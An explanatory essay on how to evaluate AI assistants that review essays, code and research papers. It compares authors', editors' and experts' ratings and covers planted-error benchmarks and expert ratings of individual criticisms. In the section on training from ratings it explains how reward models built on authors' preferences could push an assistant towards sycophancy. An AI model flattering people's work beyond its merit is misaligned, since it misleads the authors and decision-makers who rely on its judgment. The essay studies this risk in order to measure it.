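# Whose satisfaction should count when evaluating AI assistants that judge people's work

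## AI feedback and the people who judge it

An AI feedback assistant is a program that reads a person's work, such as a student's essay, a change to a computer program, a grant proposal or a research paper, and writes comments on it. Like a teacher or reviewer, it points out faults, suggests changes and sometimes adds a grade or a verdict. Current assistants run on large language models, which have learned from large amounts of text how to continue and answer text. The simplest assistants send the model a single request and pass on its reply. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems for reviewing papers, describes more elaborate designs. In one of them, separate copies of a model assess a paper's experiments, clarity and impact, and another group of copies then rewrites or drops the weak comments.

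Such assistants are widely, though unevenly, used. GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is stored and reviewed, sells one called Copilot code review. By March 2026 it did more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every proposed change. In research, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside the human ones. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that, of 1,054 British undergraduates polled in December 2025, 94% used generative AI to help with assessed work and 37% used AI tools to enhance and edit their writing.

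THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports on a poll of 11,500 educators in which only 4% named grading as a use of AI. So much of the AI feedback on essays probably reaches students without a teacher seeing it.

The obvious way to evaluate an AI assistant's feedback is to ask the people who receive it. Their opinions are clearly relevant and easy to collect, but it is much less clear whether they reflect the quality of the feedback.

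### Two reviews of one paper

In an invented example, a team tests a reading programme in twelve schools, with fifty pupils in each. Six schools, picked at random, adopt the programme, and the other six carry on as before. The team compares the 300 pupils in the programme with the 300 others and finds a difference with a p-value of 0.003, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about three times in a thousand if the programme did nothing. The team concludes in its paper that the programme works.

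The test is wrong because it treats the 600 pupils as independent. Pupils in the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, and schools, not individual pupils, were randomly assigned to the programme. If schoolmates are about as similar as usual, a correct test on the same data could easily give a p-value of around 0.3, which is almost no evidence of an effect.

The paper gets two reviews. The first, at 900 words, praises the question and the writing, then makes eleven sensible suggestions, such as defining two abbreviations, relabelling a figure, citing some earlier programmes and saying more about how the teachers learned the method. None of them concerns the statistical test. The second review, in three sentences, points out that schools were randomly assigned, so the analysis must compare schools, but the reported test compares pupils, and the main claim has no support until the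 test is redone.

On a five-point scale, the author might well give the long review a 5 and the short one a 2. The long one is friendly and shows signs of careful reading, and the author could address it in an afternoon. The short one calls the paper's result into question. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) concedes the old worry that authors may simply choose the review that gives them less to do. But Li, a researcher who objects to AI-written reviews, thinks a long review that misses the core scientific issues is far worse than a little bias in the ratings. Li also points out that the burden depends on the rules. Journals commonly require a written answer to every comment, and an author who must answer eleven trivial points may like the long review less.

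The author's rating could also depend on timing. The same three-sentence review might get a 5 a week before submission, when it saves the author from a public mistake, and a 2 after submission, when it may keep the paper from being published. Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, asked authors which uses of AI review they favoured, and checking their own manuscripts before submission was the clear favourite.

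The editor has to decide whether to publish, and the short review is nearly enough to decide that. An editor who knows the statistics would rate it highly, but one who has only skimmed the paper sees eleven specific points against one curt paragraph and may well side with the author. Li makes this complaint about King and Worthington's (2026) experiment in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, where former journal editors chose between AI and human reviews. Li argues that the editors could not truly judge a review's scientific depth without reading the paper closely.

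The reader may be a school official with a budget who is deciding whether to buy the programme. The official will see neither review, but if shown both and told about the fault, would immediately choose the short one, because the long one leads the school district to pay for a programme with no evidence behind it. Nobody asks the official for a rating, although the official has more at stake in the fault than the other two people.

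### The groups

Four names will do for the people involved. The *recipient* is the person whose work is judged. The *supervisor* is responsible for the work or for the decision about it. An *affected third party* depends on the work but seldom sees the feedback. An *outside expert* is a qualified person with no stake in the work whom the evaluator asks to judge the feedback; for the reading programme, a statistician who knows neither the authors nor the journal. Three of the four come with the work itself, and they look like this in the four settings:

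| Work | Recipient | Supervisor | Affected third party | Purpose of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | Student | Teacher | Later teachers and employers, who rely on what the student can do | The student learns, and writes better next time |
| Code | Programmer who proposes the change | Maintainer or code owner | Users of the software | The code as a whole gets sounder, and work keeps moving |
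| Grant proposal | Applicant | Programme officer | The public that pays, and those the research should help | The funder chooses well, and the applicant can strengthen the project |
| Research paper | Author | Editor, or area chair at a conference | Readers who rely on the findings | The editor decides well, and the author corrects the paper |

The last column matters most because we can't judge feedback without knowing its purpose. Essays are unusual because the essay itself hardly matters. Under the definition in *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026), educational feedback should tell learners how they are doing against a goal and how to close the gap. An assistant that turns a weak essay into a good one has therefore failed if the student's next essay is no better.

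In code review, by contrast, the product counts. According to Google's *Code Review Standards*, the main purpose of code review is to improve the overall health of the company's code over time. The standards also require that developers can get on with their tasks, so a reviewer who blocks everything is also doing the job badly. The supervisor has a formal role here, because a change at Google needs both a check by another engineer and approval from a code owner, who answers for that part of the code.

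Peer review serves both editors and authors, and people disagree about whose needs come first. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, holds that peer review helps editors decide what to publish and often helps authors and editors improve the reporting. It makes the editor ultimately responsible for the content. Lemberger and colleagues, by contrast, call authors the "main beneficiaries" of AI-assisted review. Someone will lean towards the editor's or the author's rating depending on which view they take. Babker (2026), in *AI-assisted peer review*, warns that AI can save editors and reviewers time while moving work onto authors, who must then reformat data or rerun analyses, sometimes in response to a false alarm. In that case, an editor's high rating may reflect time saved by giving the author more work.

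Grant proposals have stricter rules than other kinds of work. Since June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has barred the use of generative AI in its peer review to protect confidentiality, as Babker recounts. The rule concerns reviewers, not applicants who run a draft through an assistant or funders that use software to sort proposals before anyone reads them in full.

The groups are roles, and people move between them. A maintainer who submits a change to someone else's project becomes a recipient. A journal's own reviewers don't fit well into any of the groups. They are qualified to rate an AI review, but the AI might replace them, so they don't count as outside experts here.

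### What people say, what they do, and what happens to the work

A *satisfaction rating* is a score for how good or helpful someone found the feedback. *Uptake* is the share of comments that the recipient acts on. *Outcomes* are what happens afterwards to the work or the student, such as fewer bugs, a corrected analysis, or a better second essay.

GitHub collects the first two from its users. Programmers can give a Copilot comment a thumbs up or down, and the company also measures whether they resolve the problems Copilot flags in a change before merging it into the project. In August 2026, GitHub added a menu for closing a comment, with the choices "Addressed", "Won't fix" and "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026). The menu helps distinguish comments that programmers ignore because they are false from those that are true but not worth the trouble. A count of ignored comments combines the two.

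In education, at least, nobody has shown that the three kinds of evidence agree, which they would need to do for ratings to stand in for the other two. Meyer and colleagues, who report on a meeting of 50 researchers, found little evidence that students' opinions of feedback predict their engagement with it or their gains in performance. They cite recent studies in which students' ratings seemed to depend more on the credibility of whoever gave the feedback than on its quality. They consider using the feedback essential but not sufficient, because some students act on comments and do not improve.

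The reading-programme paper shows how widely the measures can differ. Suppose the author makes all eleven changes from the long review and ignores the short one. The long review then has a rating of 5 and an uptake of 100%, while the short review has a rating of 2 and an uptake of zero. The published paper has a clearer figure but still makes a false claim of proof. Uptake is misleading here because it gives equal weight to relabelling a figure and correcting a test. An evaluator who weighted comments by importance would need an independent way to determine which ones were important.

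Outcomes come closest to what everybody cares about, but they are the hardest to measure. Babker's list of measures includes improvements in manuscripts and later corrections or retractions, which may take years to appear. The evaluator also needs a comparison, since authors improve papers without help. Many studies therefore stop before measuring outcomes. King and Worthington found that AI judges and former editors preferred AI reviews to human ones of unusually high quality, but they state that they did not measure how much the revisions improved the papers.

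### How ratings become training data

Ratings matter more because developers can use them to shape the assistant as well as to report on it. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where "human feedback" means people's judgments of the model's output. In this case, that output is itself feedback on somebody's work.

The method has three steps. First, developers have the assistant write two or more answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer. The developers then use many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which output a person would prefer. This model can score new outputs, most of which no person will ever read. Finally, the reward model scores the assistant's outputs, and the training procedure gradually adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

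If the raters are authors like the one above, their ratings won't show that the statistical test is wrong. The reviews they rate 5 differ from those they rate 2 in length, warmth and how little they ask the author to change. The reward model will therefore tend to give high scores to reviews with those features, and training will push the assistant towards writing them. One likely result is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or praising them beyond what the facts or their work deserve. If enough authors recognise when a review has caught a serious error and rate it highly, training will instead push the assistant towards catching such errors. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is stronger.

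Developers have already used recipients' reactions as training data. Wu and colleagues describe RbtAct, a system that uses rebuttals, authors' written replies to their reviewers, to learn which comments lead to action. Another system, GoodPoint, uses authors' responses to identify comments that are both valid and actionable. These signals are closer to uptake than to satisfaction, which probably makes them better. But they share a weakness with uptake, because authors also readily act on trivial comments, such as requests to define abbreviations.

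Ratings can also influence an assistant without a reward model. GitHub chose a more advanced model partly because of users' ratings. It reports that the switch raised the rate of positive reactions by 6% but made reviews 16% slower, and that it considered this the right tradeoff.

Someone evaluating such an assistant should therefore start with a check on quality that does not depend on anyone's satisfaction, such as putting a known fault into a paper and seeing whether the assistant finds it. Without such a check, there is nothing to compare the ratings with. The evaluator should next collect ratings from each group separately, compare them, and correct for length so that eleven small points do not outscore one serious point just because they take up more space. The evaluator can then look at what recipients change and whether their work improves, and only after that decide how much weight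 to give each group's judgment. The evaluator should decide what to train on last, because a misleading rating spoils one evaluation, while a reward model built on such ratings affects every review the assistant later writes.

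## Checking feedback quality without asking who is satisfied

Researchers have used three methods to check AI feedback without relying on satisfaction ratings. They have compared an AI reviewer's verdict on a paper with the human verdict, planted errors in papers to see how many the AI finds, and asked experts to judge each criticism separately. The best-developed versions of all three methods test feedback on research papers.

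### Matching the human verdict

Conferences make thousands of accept and reject decisions, so it is easy to check how often an AI reviewer's recommendations match them. But these human decisions are too noisy to serve as an answer key.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has measured this noise twice. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the experiment they ran as its chairs in 2014, when they sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees working independently. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the decisions were:

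| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, about a quarter. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and Committee 2 rejected 21 of those, almost half. The committees agreed on the other 74%, but that much agreement is easy to reach when a conference rejects most of what it receives. A program that rejected every paper unread would have agreed with Committee 1 on 123 papers, the same number as Committee 2 did.

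The results were much the same in 2021, when the conference was more than five times larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that two committees disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers. Committees deciding at random, with the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. When the organisers asked the senior reviewers about the papers that had split the committees, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In some other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. An AI reviewer that found the incorrect proof would lose marks if the evaluator compared its review with that of the committee that missed it.

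Part of the noise is difference of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Once they removed harshness, the shared and personal parts each accounted for about half of the remaining variation. They also found that scores correlated with the number of citations seven years later for rejected papers but not for accepted ones, so the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's worth, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge. They also warn that decisions can be consistent without being correct, as would happen if two committees both chose papers by the length of the reference list.

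Even a perfectly reliable verdict would be little evidence of good feedback. An AI reviewer could recommend rejecting the reading-programme paper because of its undefined abbreviations and agree with an editor who rejected it because of the statistical test. Some assistants don't give a verdict. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 contained no scores or recommendations, so Biswas and colleagues needed another way to test them.

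### Planting errors

Each paper contained planted errors, so the researchers knew in advance of at least one fault in it. The method also suits grant proposals, and a fictitious manuscript with planted faults can test editors' ratings.

The team's benchmark, SPECS, is named after five types of fault: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Biswas and colleagues started with 120 papers from the previous year's conference that had source files available online. They gave a language model a paper's source, a type of fault and some examples, and asked for an edit that would introduce that type of fault. The model had to supply the original passage and its location, the altered passage, and a reason a reviewer should catch the fault. A program accepted the edit only if the original passage was at that location and the altered source still compiled into a readable paper.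 This produced 783 altered papers with one planted fault each.

The team then had two AI reviewers read every altered paper. The simpler one was a language model given a single prompt asking for a review. The other was the full AAAI-26 system, which examines the five areas in turn, drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. A language model judge, which was told the planted fault, then checked each review. It counted the fault as caught only if the review explicitly identified that specific error and the judge could quote the passage, so a general complaint about weak experiments would not count.

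| Type of fault | What it concerns | Altered papers | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the gap in earlier work, the main claim | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | Clarity and organisation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | Comparisons, measures, reading of the data | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | Novelty and relation to earlier work | 154 | 26% | 45% |
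| All | | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system found more faults of every type, with the largest gain in story. It did worst on significance, where it caught fewer than half. The stage that deals only with significance had caught 53%, so the final review left out some faults the system had already found.

These figures are reliable only if the planted faults are errors a reviewer ought to report, and two people who inspected a sample of 35 agreed that just 22 were. They accepted six of the seven correctness faults but only three of seven for presentation and three of seven for significance. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that some of the "misses" in presentation and significance were sensible omissions, so the correctness figures probably deserve more trust. The judge's decisions held up better when two other people checked 40 of them, and both agreed with 39.

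The difficulty of the test depends heavily on how the evaluator makes the faults. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes planting errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so easy for current models that the test was useless, so Litvak made it harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. Of the 100 errors in the final set, the best system caught 71, and all the systems pooled caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't tell whether they tried many analyses and published the one that worked, and a careful reviewer would ask. An evaluator who plants only false statements will therefore probably overestimate how well an assistant finds faults.

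Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those in ordinary papers, or how common each type is in ordinary papers. Litvak considers this the most important limitation of the benchmark, and it applies to SPECS too. An assistant could score 90% by catching ten common slips and still miss the kind of mistake that ruins most bad papers.

The method can also be unfair to a reviewer that sets priorities. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that two systems that give only the five to ten most important comments on each paper scored low. They point out that the scores may understate these systems' value, since an editor may well prefer a short list.

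### Precision and recall

The percentages in SPECS measure *recall*, the share of the faults present that a review finds. They say nothing about *precision*, the share of a review's comments that are correct:

- recall = faults found ÷ faults present
- precision = correct comments ÷ all comments

A reviewer can raise its recall by criticizing everything. In Litvak's test, the more successful systems generally made more comments. The best one made 512 on ten papers, and nobody checked whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct.

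In the reading-programme example, the paper already has a faulty statistical test. An evaluator plants four more errors: a wrong percentage, two swapped column headings, a misquoted earlier study, and a deleted sentence about pupils who left during the year. An AI assistant then writes a review with ten comments, and an expert checks each one.

| What the comment turns out to be | Comments |
|---|---|
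| Correct, about a planted error | 3 |
| Correct, about the faulty statistical test | 1 |
| Correct, about another fault in the original paper | 3 |
| Wrong | 3 |

The review found three of the four planted errors, so its recall on them is 75%. Seven of its ten comments are correct, so its precision is 70%.

The evaluator could not have calculated the second figure from the planted errors alone. Precision is 30% if every unmatched comment counts as a false alarm, and 100% if every unmatched comment counts as correct. A SPECS-style test would also give no credit for the comment about the statistical test, the most valuable one in the review. Nobody can calculate recall on all the paper's faults, planted and original, without a complete list of the original ones.

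Unmatched comments are a practical problem because real papers contain many errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes in each. The researchers checked 316 of these flags themselves, in 60 papers, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0% of them. These figures cover only clear-cut mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, because the researchers told the checker to ignore matters of judgment like experimental design.

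An evaluator can also check for false alarms by giving the assistant a copy of the paper with no planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. They planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in other copies of the same papers and compared twelve reviewing systems. On the machine-learning papers, an evaluator who looked only at false alarms would have picked Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence prompt. It had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 3.5% of its flags, but found only 11% of the planted errors. GPT-5.5 with long instructions found 81%, and about 13% of its flags were false.

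The false-alarm rates are probably too low, though, because they count only comments found to be clearly false. A language model first set aside any comment that was vague or open to interpretation, and further checks, mostly by other models, then determined which of the rest were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were by far the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An author who receives a false one may waste time rechecking a correct derivation.

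### Judging each criticism separately

Planted errors are also a poor test of whether a comment matters. Somebody has to judge that by reading the comment and the paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to do this for 82 papers in their own subfields, all from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' human reviewers and some from AI reviewers running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers read the same early version of each paper that the human reviewers had seen, along with any code and supplementary files.

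Ratings of this kind are *item-level ratings*: judgments of each criticism instead of the review as a whole. The scientists answered up to three questions about each one, in a fixed order:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt meant "not correct", and the rating stopped there.
2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant? A typo would be marginal. The lowest grade was for points that the reviewer would have done better to leave out.
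3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

The order prevents a false criticism from getting credit for being important or well argued. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, gets the highest grade for significance and has enough evidence. The ten-comment review above has 70% precision, but if only four of its seven correct comments get the highest grade for significance, and one of those four lacks enough evidence, only three of the ten are fully positive.

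On an average paper, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were fully positive, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer the scientists considered best on that paper. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 53.1% and Gemini 3.0 Pro 50.2%, neither clearly different from the best human reviewer. All three were well above the lowest-rated human reviewer, who had 36.2%.

GPT-5.2 won even though it was less accurate than the best human reviewers, who were correct 92.3% of the time compared with its 86.2%. The other two models were slightly less accurate than GPT-5.2. The AI reviewers made up for their lower accuracy because their correct criticisms were more often significant.

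The instructions may explain part of that. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to list at most five major problems, while the human reviewers could include minor ones and averaged nearly nine points each. The researchers regard the limit as a stricter bar for the AI, but it could just as well raise the AI's percentage of positive ratings by letting it leave out its weaker points. The best human reviewers still received 544 fully positive ratings in total, about twice GPT-5.2's 259. An author who wants to know every important problem with a paper may care more about the total than the percentage.

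In their written comments, the scientists complained most often about the AI reviewers' ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that the collaboration keeps them internally and nobody expects them in a paper. Another common complaint was that the AI reviewers' demands were too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper. In these cases the AI reviewer had often noticed a real but minor issue and treated it as major. Sometimes it was simply wrong, as when Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an air-quality paper for ignoring a known bias that the paper spends eight lines correcting. These models date from late 2025, so newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

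The AI reviewers also repeated one another. Two criticisms of the same paper from different AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for criticisms from two humans. Some of this gap comes from the AI reviewers' shorter lists, because long lists produce more pairs that don't match. Even so, an editor shouldn't treat three AI reviewers who agree as three independent opinions. Of the AI criticisms, 26% had no counterpart in any human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. An evaluator who used the human reviews as an answer key would have marked all of these unmatched criticisms as errors.

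### How far the experts agreed

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same 908 criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness for 85.8% of them. Among the criticisms both considered correct, they agreed on significance 59.9% of the time. Where both also saw at least marginal significance, they agreed on the evidence 88.0% of the time.

The figure for correctness is less reassuring than it looks, because most criticisms were correct and two people who approve of nearly everything will usually agree. The scientists both accepted 743 criticisms, both rejected 36 and disagreed on 129. Of the 165 criticisms that at least one of them considered wrong, they agreed on only 36, or 22%. Statistical measures that allow for chance agreement differ widely for correctness. Cohen's kappa is 0.28, which is low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while Gwet's AC1, which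 is less affected by lopsided ratings, is 0.82. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1, with good reason, but an evaluator who wants to identify false criticisms should pay more attention to the 22%.

Agreement on significance was poor by any measure, and the 60.0% and 48.2% depend on those ratings. Comparing the two figures is more reliable than relying on any single rating, since the same scientist rated the human and AI reviews of a paper and a strict rater would be strict with both. Bias for or against AI could still affect the comparison, because the scientists could tell which reviews were AI-written from the survey at the end, which referred to them that way.

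Expert time is expensive, so Kim and colleagues also built PeerReview Bench, in which an AI judge replaces the experts on 78 of the papers. Precision here is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that the judge rates as fully positive. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes. GPT-5.4, limited to five criticisms per paper, had a precision of 94% and a recall of 27%. With a limit of fifteen, its recall rose to 42% and its precision did not fall, so the low recall came partly from the limit. Low recall also shows only that the AI missed faults those particular humans mentioned, not that it missed the other faults in the paper.

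On the 908 criticisms that two experts rated, AI judges agreed with an expert about as often as the experts agreed with each other. However, the benchmark's results don't match the experts' ratings very well. GPT-5.2 has a precision of 89% on the benchmark, but the scientists rated 60% of its criticisms fully positive. The figures are 75% and 53% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53% and 50% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark used a slightly newer version of the review software and four fewer papers, but these differences seem too small to explain a gap of 29 points for one model and 3 for another. Kim and colleagues examined one AI judge's errors and found that it sometimes accepted false criticisms because they sounded technical and precise. Until someone explains the gap, it would be safer to use an AI judge for a first pass and have experts recheck a sample.

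Item-level rating by experts is the only one of these checks that covers correctness, importance and false alarms together. But the raters are outside experts, one of the groups whose judgment the evaluator wants to test, so using their ratings as the standard will favor outside experts over authors and editors almost by definition. Planted errors avoid this circularity, at least for clear-cut faults. An evaluator can show all three groups the same two reviews, one that catches a serious planted error and one that misses it, and see which group prefers the review that caught it.

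## Comparing the ratings of recipients, supervisors and outside experts

The largest comparison of the three groups so far concerns reviews written by people, not by AI. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), 7,740 volunteers rated reviews of papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2022 conference. Volunteers received each review with its paper, gave the review an overall score on a seven-point scale, and marked from −2 to 2 how far they agreed that the reviewer understood the paper, covered everything required, supported the criticisms and gave constructive feedback. They completed 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews.

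| Evaluators | Number | What they rated | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3,429 | All reviews of up to two of their own papers | Recipients |
| Meta-reviewers, who each oversee many papers | 493 | Reviews of one paper in their charge | Supervisors |
| Reviewers | 2,395 | Other people's reviews of a paper they had also reviewed | None of the three |
| External reviewers | 1,423 | All reviews of one paper in their field that they had not handled | Outside experts |

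Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that gave their papers higher scores. The other three groups showed no strong trend in either direction.

### Same author, same paper, opposite verdicts

That trend could appear even if authors were unbiased. Unfavourable reviews might be worse or shorter, or the authors who receive them might be stricter raters. If one author gives every review a 6 and receives two favourable ones, while another gives every review a 4 and receives two unfavourable ones, the favourable reviews average two points more, although neither author's ratings depend on the verdict. Earlier studies had found the same trend without ruling out such explanations.

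Goldberg and colleagues dealt with this by matching. They looked for pairs of reviews, one recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection, that met three conditions:

1. The same author had rated both, and both were about the same paper.
2. The longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter.
3. At least two people other than the authors had rated each review, and their average scores for the two reviews were within a point of each other.

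The first condition removes differences between strict and generous authors, and between good and bad papers. The second removes most of the difference in length, and the third removes most of the difference in quality as other people judged it. In the remaining 418 pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. The favourable review had an 82% chance of getting the higher score, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if authors were indifferent to the verdict. This is *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate feedback higher because its verdict is favourable to oneself.

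The matching on quality is loose, but that does not fully explain the result. Even if the other raters had scored the favourable review a full point higher in all 418 pairs, 0.41 points of the difference would remain unexplained.

A harder objection is that the third condition treats other people's opinion as the standard. An author may know that an unfavourable review rests on a misreading nobody else noticed, in which case the low rating is correct. If this happened often, we would expect authors to mark unfavourable reviews down most for poor understanding of the paper. But they marked them down on all four criteria, by 1.28 points for support, 1.15 for constructiveness, 1.12 for understanding and 0.97 for coverage. That looks more like general displeasure than the detection of misreadings, though some authors were surely right. Authors had nothing to gain from giving low ratings, which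 affected neither the decision on their paper nor the reviewer.

The pattern is similar at journals. Weber, Katz and colleagues (2002), in *Author Perception of Peer Review*, found that authors' satisfaction was associated with acceptance but not with the quality of the review. This is one of the earlier studies that, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, did not rule out other explanations.

In *Duration and quality of the peer review process*, Huisman and Smits (2017) analysed 3,500 reports from SciRev, a website where authors describe their experience with journals. On a scale from 0 to 5, authors whose papers were accepted gave the process an average rating of 4.0, while those whose papers were rejected gave it 2.2. Rejected authors had also waited longer for a first answer, which could have annoyed them. But accepted authors' ratings were still about two points higher after Huisman and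 Smits adjusted for the wait, the number of review rounds and reports, the field and a few other factors. Authors chose whether to post, so the averages may not hold for authors in general.

The SciRev comments also suggest that little of authors' dissatisfaction concerns the reviews themselves. Of 961 critical comments, 45% were about editors or their offices, 39% were about delay, and only 15% were about poor reports. An AI assistant that answers within minutes may therefore get good ratings for its speed, regardless of how good its comments are.

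Authors usually learn both the reviewers' recommendations and the editor's final decision before they rate a review, so the effects of the two on their ratings are hard to separate. Pranić, Malički and colleagues (2021), in *Is the quality of reviews reflected in editors' and authors' satisfaction*, avoided this problem by using 331 authors' opinions from before the editor's decision. Authors at the study's 12 journals were most satisfied with reviews that recommended acceptance, but reviews that recommended revision scored highest on the Review Quality Instrument, a standard scoring form. However, *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports*, a study that compares reviewers whom authors had suggested with other reviewers, points out that this form measures how detailed and thorough a review is, not whether its criticisms are valid or the reviewer found the paper's flaws.

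### Editors' ratings and known flaws

One study, *Reliability of Editors' Subjective Quality Ratings of Peer Reviews of Manuscripts* (1998) by Callaham and colleagues, compared editors' ratings of reviewers with how many known flaws the reviewers reported in a manuscript. Over three and a half years, the editors of a journal rated 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also had 124 of these reviewers assess a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Reviewers whom the editors rated highly reported about twice as many of the flaws as those whom they rated poorly.

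The correlation between a reviewer's average rating and the number of flaws reported was 0.53, so the ratings account for a little over a quarter of the variation in flaws reported. How often reviewers agreed with the editor's final decision had little to do with either measure, which is one more reason not to judge an AI reviewer by whether its verdicts match human ones.

The 0.53 applies to averages of several reviews by the same person, not to single ratings. Differences between reviewers explained only about 20% of the variation in individual ratings. This is less of a problem for an AI assistant, because an evaluator can average hundreds of ratings of the same assistant.

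A bigger problem is that editors may have recognised weak reviewers by signs that don't work for AI. A careless person tends to write a short, vague report, and an editor can spot such a report without opening the manuscript. An AI assistant will write a long, specific report whether or not it has found the main fault. The link between editors' ratings and flaws found is therefore probably weaker for AI reviews than it was for human reviews in 1998, but nobody seems to have repeated the test.

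Raters may also miss small improvements. A review of trials by Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, describes a trial in which trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Across six other comparisons, training made little or no difference to how highly editors and others rated the reviews. These comparisons mostly involved different reviewers and manuscripts, so the two results don't contradict Callaham. They suggest people can pick out a reviewer who finds twice as many errors as the rest, but perhaps not one who finds a fifth more.

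Comparing Callaham with Weber can't fairly show that only editors can judge reviews, because nobody gave the authors a test with known flaws. Still, the editors did pass a test of some kind, and authors' ratings have mostly followed the decisions on their papers.

*Peer Review Quality and Transparency of the Peer-Review Process* defends the use of authors' ratings by citing earlier work in which they agreed with editors' ratings of the same reviews. Authors' ratings could still have an outcome bias. If authors and editors both prefer a careful review to a careless one, their ratings will rise and fall together, even if every author also takes a point off for a rejection. They could also agree because the same irrelevant features impress both of them. In a separate trial by Goldberg and colleagues, both reviewers and meta-reviewers gave higher scores to reviews that the researchers had padded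 with useless text.

### What supervisors want

Supervisors have no paper at stake, but their workload may affect their ratings. Pranić and colleagues asked editors whether a review arrived on time and how much it influenced the decision. Both are reasonable criteria, and reviews that the editors called influential tended to score higher on the quality form. But a review can be influential because it makes a difficult decision easy. An editor with forty manuscripts waiting may be grateful for a confident AI review, even when the review is wrong.

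A teacher or a maintainer may likewise rate an AI assistant highly because it saves them time, for example by answering students' routine questions about commas or catching formatting errors that the maintainer is tired of pointing out. An evaluator should record that benefit, but it isn't evidence that the assistant finds serious faults. Asking supervisors separately about time saved and about the correctness of specific comments would help distinguish convenience from accuracy.

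Supervisors may also favour their own choices. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, authors suggest some reviewers and editors suggest others. *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* reports that editors gave lower quality ratings to the reviewers suggested by authors. The editors knew who had suggested each reviewer, and the researchers think this probably raised their opinion of the people they had picked themselves. The difference was very small, but a head of department who has just bought an AI assistant could favour it in the same way when rating it.

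### Authors and committee members at AAAI-26

The AAAI-26 conference, which gave every paper an AI review, offers the best look at how different groups rate AI feedback. Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to rate both the AI reviews and the human ones, and received 5,834 responses:

| Respondents | Responses about AI reviews | Responses about human reviews |
|---|---|---|
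| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 |
| Senior committee members | 117 | 433 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 |

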